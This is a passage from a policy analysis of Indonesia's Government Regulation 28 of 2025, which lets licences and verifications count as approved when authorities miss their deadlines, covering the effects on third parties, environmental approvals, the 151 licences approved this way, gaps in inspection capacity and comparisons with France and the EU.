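| Medium-high | Business number and verified standard certificate | The responsible authority verifies compliance | OSS marks the certificate as verified |
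| High | Business number and licence | The responsible authority verifies compliance | OSS issues the licence |

OSS makes automated decisions at the two lower levels. At the two higher levels, approval is deemed to be given if an authority does not respond, even though OSS produces the document.

Even a low-risk business number can affect third parties. For micro and small businesses, Article 234 lets the number also serve as proof of compliance with the national product standard or as a declaration that the products are halal. Customers who rely on either are trusting the business's own statement.

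### When an authority does not answer

A medium-high-risk business first receives a certificate marked as unverified, which allows it to prepare but not to operate. Once the business reports that it meets the standards, OSS forwards the report to the responsible authority, which must verify it within the deadline for that sector. Under Article 225 of Government Regulation 28, OSS automatically marks the certificate as verified if the authority sends no result. Article 230 has the same rule for high-risk businesses, except that OSS issues a licence.

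The word "verified" is misleading on such a certificate. A bank or insurer that reads it will assume somebody inspected the premises. The Indonesian text uses *telah diverifikasi* after a real verification and *telah terverifikasi* when nobody answered by the deadline, but both mean "has been verified", and few readers would notice the difference. The certificate could state instead that nobody answered by the deadline.

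Neither article repeats the Government Administration Law's requirement that the application be complete. If Bimasakti is right that silence cannot approve an incomplete application, a company could hold a printed licence from OSS that has no legal basis, and its neighbours would have no way of knowing.

It is also a little unclear who issues these licences. VOI's *Minister Of Industry Agus Calls 151 Business Permits Terbit Evidence* (2025) quotes the investment minister, Rosan Roeslani, as saying that if a ministry has agreed to answer in ten days and does not, "I will automatically issue the permit". Under Article 230, however, OSS issues it. For many licences there is no practical difference, because the investment ministry runs OSS and issues licences either itself or in the name of other ministers. But Article 138 gives other licences to the head of a provincial or local licensing office,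 who acts for the governor, regent or mayor. A warehouse licence that a mayor's office failed to check would presumably still count as the mayor's decision.

The scope of the rule is uncertain too. In June 2025 Susiwijono Moegiarso, secretary of the coordinating ministry for economic affairs, said that deemed approval would apply in five ministries that handle basic requirements such as land use, and in six technical sectors. VOI lists the sectors as agriculture, energy and minerals, industry, tourism, fisheries and manpower. Articles 225 and 230 contain no such limit. Health is not on the list, so a private clinic whose licence needs verification could receive deemed approval under the articles but not under the announcement.

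### Land, sea and environmental approvals

A company normally needs approval for its location, its environmental impact and any new building before it can get a business licence. Government Regulation 28 sets deadlines for these steps in working days, but what happens if officials don't respond in time varies by step.

| Step | Deadline | If the authority is silent |
|---|---|---|
| Land office's opinion on a proposed site | 20 days | The authority approves the location without it |
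| Fisheries ministry's recommendation on an island under 100 km² | 14 days | The procedure continues without it |
| Forestry ministry's recommendation on using the sea in a nature reserve | 15 days | The procedure continues without it |
| Issue of an approval to use marine space | 6 days after payment | OSS issues the approval |
| Technical approval for wastewater or emissions | 30 days | The company can apply for environmental approval without it |
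| Review of an environmental impact analysis | 50 days, then 10 for the decision | No rule in the articles on the analysis |

Most of these rules allow a decision to go ahead without an adviser's input, which is milder than granting the approval automatically. An official still has to assess a plan for a hotel on a small island, but may have to do so without advice from the ministry with expertise on the reefs. When the fisheries ministry asks other ministries about a project at sea, it can proceed without their answers after five days unless the advice concerns defence, which the drafters evidently considered too important to skip. There is no such exception for the recommendation on nature reserves.

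If the local government has connected a detailed spatial plan to OSS, the system compares the proposed site with the plan and approves or refuses the location without an official. OSS also decides by itself on the standard environmental form for certain medium-low-risk businesses. Article 53(3) provides only for approvals, so the legal basis for automatic refusals must come from elsewhere in the licensing law.

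Indonesia's environmental impact analysis, known as Amdal, is for projects likely to cause serious environmental effects. *Indonesia's New Business Licensing Paradigm*, by Lohff, Squire and colleagues, states that an analysis now also counts as approved if the authority does not respond. Articles 86 to 93 of Government Regulation 28, which govern the review, set deadlines but contain no such rule. The review team must involve people directly affected by the project, and an automatic approval could bypass them.

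A high-risk business that needs an Amdal must have one before it can get its licence, but there may still be a gap. Article 230 requires OSS to issue the licence if the authority does not report whether the business has met the requirements. Read literally, this applies even to a business without an Amdal. Article 4 normally requires environmental approval first, so OSS should block the application if it has been programmed to do so.

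A company may also start clearing land while still seeking environmental approval, because Article 11 treats clearing as part of acquiring the land. Lohff and colleagues warn that this could increase deforestation. They note that a moratorium still protects primary forest and peatland from most projects, but not from national strategic projects or those in special economic zones.

These two groups also benefit from Article 232 of Government Regulation 28, which lets high-risk businesses in special economic zones and industrial estates receive a licence before meeting its requirements. They lose the licence if they never meet them. National strategic projects also get the licence early, but the article exempts them from meeting the ordinary licence requirements afterwards. Other legislation on strategic projects may impose some similar requirements.

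### The 151 licences

By 17 October 2025, authorities had approved 132 licences by not responding in time, and by 26 November the total was 151, according to Rosan's figures in VOI. If the count began in early October, as the report suggests, 132 licences were approved this way in the first two weeks and only 19 in the next 40 days. OSS may have worked through a backlog, or ministries may have started to answer on time, which would support the government's argument for deadlines.

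The industry minister, Agus Gumiwang Kartasasmita, called the 151 licences proof that the regulation makes business easier. In each case, an authority had failed to report on a business that the regulation required it to check. VOI gives no breakdown by sector or risk level, so the licences could be for hotels or mines. It also gives no figure for licences that an authority later revoked. The government does not appear to have published a newer national total.

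The 151 deemed approvals are few compared with the licences that OSS grants automatically. Open Data Sumsel's *Persentase Pelaku Usaha yang yang memperoleh* (2026) reports that 2,224 businesses in the province of South Sumatra obtained licences in 2025, 1,817 of them (82 percent) automatically. Officials verified the other 407 and took longer than the permitted time in 105 cases. If a quarter of verifications elsewhere were also late, there would probably be far more than 151 deemed approvals nationwide. But most of 2025 had passed before the new rule took effect, and the provincial deadlines may differ from those in OSS.

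### Promises first, inspections later

For medium-low-risk businesses, Article 131 postpones the check on standards until an inspection. A food workshop can start selling the same week it promises to keep its kitchen clean. Article 39A of the Government Administration Law is supposed to make up for this by requiring authorities to supervise licence holders, but it does not specify how often they must visit.

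PPID Kota Bandung (2026), the city's public information office, counted 27,351 business projects in OSS for the first three months of 2026, of which 23,202 were low or medium-low risk. An inspector who visits four businesses a day would see 240 in 60 working days, so the city would need almost 100 inspectors to visit each of those 23,202 projects once, and the next quarter would bring more. These figures don't show how many inspectors Bandung has, and not every low-risk business needs a visit, since the regulation tells authorities to concentrate on risk. Still, most owners can probably expect to trade for a long time before an official visits.

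Article 39A lets certified professionals do some of this work, and Government Regulation 28 also lets them verify medium-high-risk businesses. That would add capacity. However, when a private assessor inspects a building for the certificate that it is fit for use, the business pays the fee, so an assessor who wants the next job has a reason to be lenient. The regulation requires a standard price, which prevents assessors from charging extra for a good result but not from competing to be the least demanding.

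Penalties have become tougher, but they deter a company only if it expects someone to find the violation. Lohff and colleagues list fines, loss of the licence, publication of violations in OSS, closure and demolition, and conclude that enforcement will be critical, particularly in forestry.

A low-risk micro business can declare that its location fits the spatial plan, and the authority then has ten working days to check. If the location does not fit, Article 33 requires the authority to notify the owner by letter and give guidance. The article does not mention closing or moving the business. This is reasonable for someone who mends clothes at home, but it would not satisfy a neighbour kept awake by a welding shop, if the rules class welding as low risk.

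### The holder's problem and the neighbour's

Bimasakti separates two kinds of legal uncertainty. In the first, a permit holder cannot prove that the permit exists, like the person in his example whom the police arrest. Government Regulation 28 largely solves this within OSS, because the system produces a licence that the holder can print. The problem remains for applications outside OSS, such as those for the land certificates Bimasakti mentions, where an applicant who hears nothing still has no document.

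Bimasakti's second problem is that third parties have no clear remedy. Like Dani, he rejects the idea of suing over silence as a government action, in his case because the 1986 court statute equates silence with a written decision. Some Indonesian lawyers would instead ask the State Administrative Court to annul the deemed approval and order the authority to make an explicit decision. Bimasakti objects that the Job Creation Law does not provide for this either.

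The certificate he proposes would give the neighbour a document to challenge. The neighbour would have the usual 21 working days from its announcement to object, and ten more working days after the result of the objection to appeal to the official's superior. If the appeal failed, the neighbour could sue.

Bimasakti counts the 90 days for a lawsuit from the announcement of the certificate, which would leave little time to sue after an objection. A neighbour who took the full 21 days to object, waited ten for the answer and took another ten to appeal would have used 41 working days, or about eight weeks, before the superior began reviewing the appeal. It would be fairer to count from the end of the objection procedure, as the Supreme Court's 2018 regulation does.

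Either way, the neighbour has to know about the certificate. Anyone can use the public part of OSS to look up spatial plans and the requirements for a type of business. But under Article 218 of Government Regulation 28, only businesses, authorities and others whom the head of the OSS agency admits can use the part that handles licences. The regulation also gives businesses an account through which they can complain, but gives neighbours no equivalent. A searchable public register would help, but few people regularly check a website for new projects in their street, so a notice at the site would reach more of them.

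### France and the EU on silence

Bimasakti takes France as his model. Under the French code on relations between the public and the administration, two months' silence normally means approval, and the applicant can ask for a letter confirming it, called an attestation. Bimasakti describes a government website where France registers these approvals, but the code requires the government to publish a list of the procedures in which silence means approval, not a register of individual approvals. An Indonesian register would therefore go further than the French model.

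Other parts of the French code give third parties more protection. If an explicit approval would require public notice, the authority must publish the application and the date on which it will be approved if the authority does not respond. A neighbour can then object while the authority still has time to refuse. The code also rules out automatic approval for most financial requests and for cases in which it would conflict with national security, public order, constitutional principles or France's international commitments.

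Under Article 13(4) of the EU's 2006 Services Directive, a service provider's authorisation counts as granted by default if the authority misses its deadline. Member states may choose a different rule if an overriding public interest justifies it, "including a legitimate interest of third parties". Neighbours' safety, for example, can justify excluding a type of permit.

Government Regulation 28 has no comparable general test. Its exceptions, such as the one for defence, appear in particular procedures. A test like the European one would require the government to explain why silence should be enough to license a high-risk business but not, for example, to approve an Amdal.

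### Which permits are safe to grant automatically

The government defends deemed approval by arguing that a deadline means little if nothing happens when an authority misses it. Susiwijono said that businesses had long complained about not knowing when a licence would arrive. Under the new rules, a decision on whether a site fits the land-use plan should take 25 working days, or 40 if the company has to correct its documents. In *Ketentuan KKPR Darat Berdasarkan PP 28/2025 dan Permeninveshil 5/2025*, Apriandi (2026), the investment ministry's director of deregulation, presents deadlines and deemed approval together as the way to give businesses certainty.

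Forestry offers some evidence for this view. The 2021 regulation already provided for deemed approval of forest-area permits but did not set a number of days, and the rule was not yet in operation, according to Unpad's *Implementasi PP 28 Tahun 2025 dan Permeninveshil Nomor 5 Tahun 2025* (2026), a set of official slides. Without a set number of days, an applicant could hardly claim that the deadline had passed. Lohff and colleagues, who worry about the effects on forests, also accept that deadlines and deemed approval could reduce officials' discretion and informal payments.

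Pressure on officials can also have unwanted effects. An official with too many files may return some for minor corrections just before the deadline, or refuse them. The regulation limits this for land-use approvals by allowing only two rounds of corrections, but an application that is still wrong after the second fails. Another official may prefer to stay silent, since a refusal needs reasons and a signature while a deemed approval needs neither. Lohff and colleagues report new penalties for officials who do not process applications, which should make silence less attractive if superiors impose them.

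A permit is a good candidate for automatic approval if a mistake would do little harm to others and an authority could undo it. A business number for a tailor meets both conditions. So does confirmation that a shop lies in a commercial zone, as long as the map in OSS is correct, because the system checks the shop's location against the map. Approving the same permits merely because an authority did not respond would be harder to defend.

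A missed deadline is a poor basis for approving a warehouse full of chemicals, a hotel on a small island or anything in a nature reserve. The damage could be permanent, and it would fall on people other than the applicant. The government's argument about delay applies to these permits too, but OSS could respond to a missed deadline without approving the permit. It could send the file to the official's superior, refund the fee or assign the inspection to a certified professional at the late authority's expense. The company would get an answer sooner, and someone would still inspect the site before approval.

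Better software might help with the documents. In April 2026, a parliamentary commission backed plans for a new version of OSS that uses AI, according to DPR RI (2026). If it could compare an uploaded fire-safety certificate with the issuer's register, an expired one would no longer get through because an official was too busy to check it. Lohff and colleagues fear that AI in licensing could instead deepen inequality and worsen land disputes. A program that relies on the land registry would repeat its mistakes, and if a village's customary land were missing from the registry, the program would not flag it as an obstacle.
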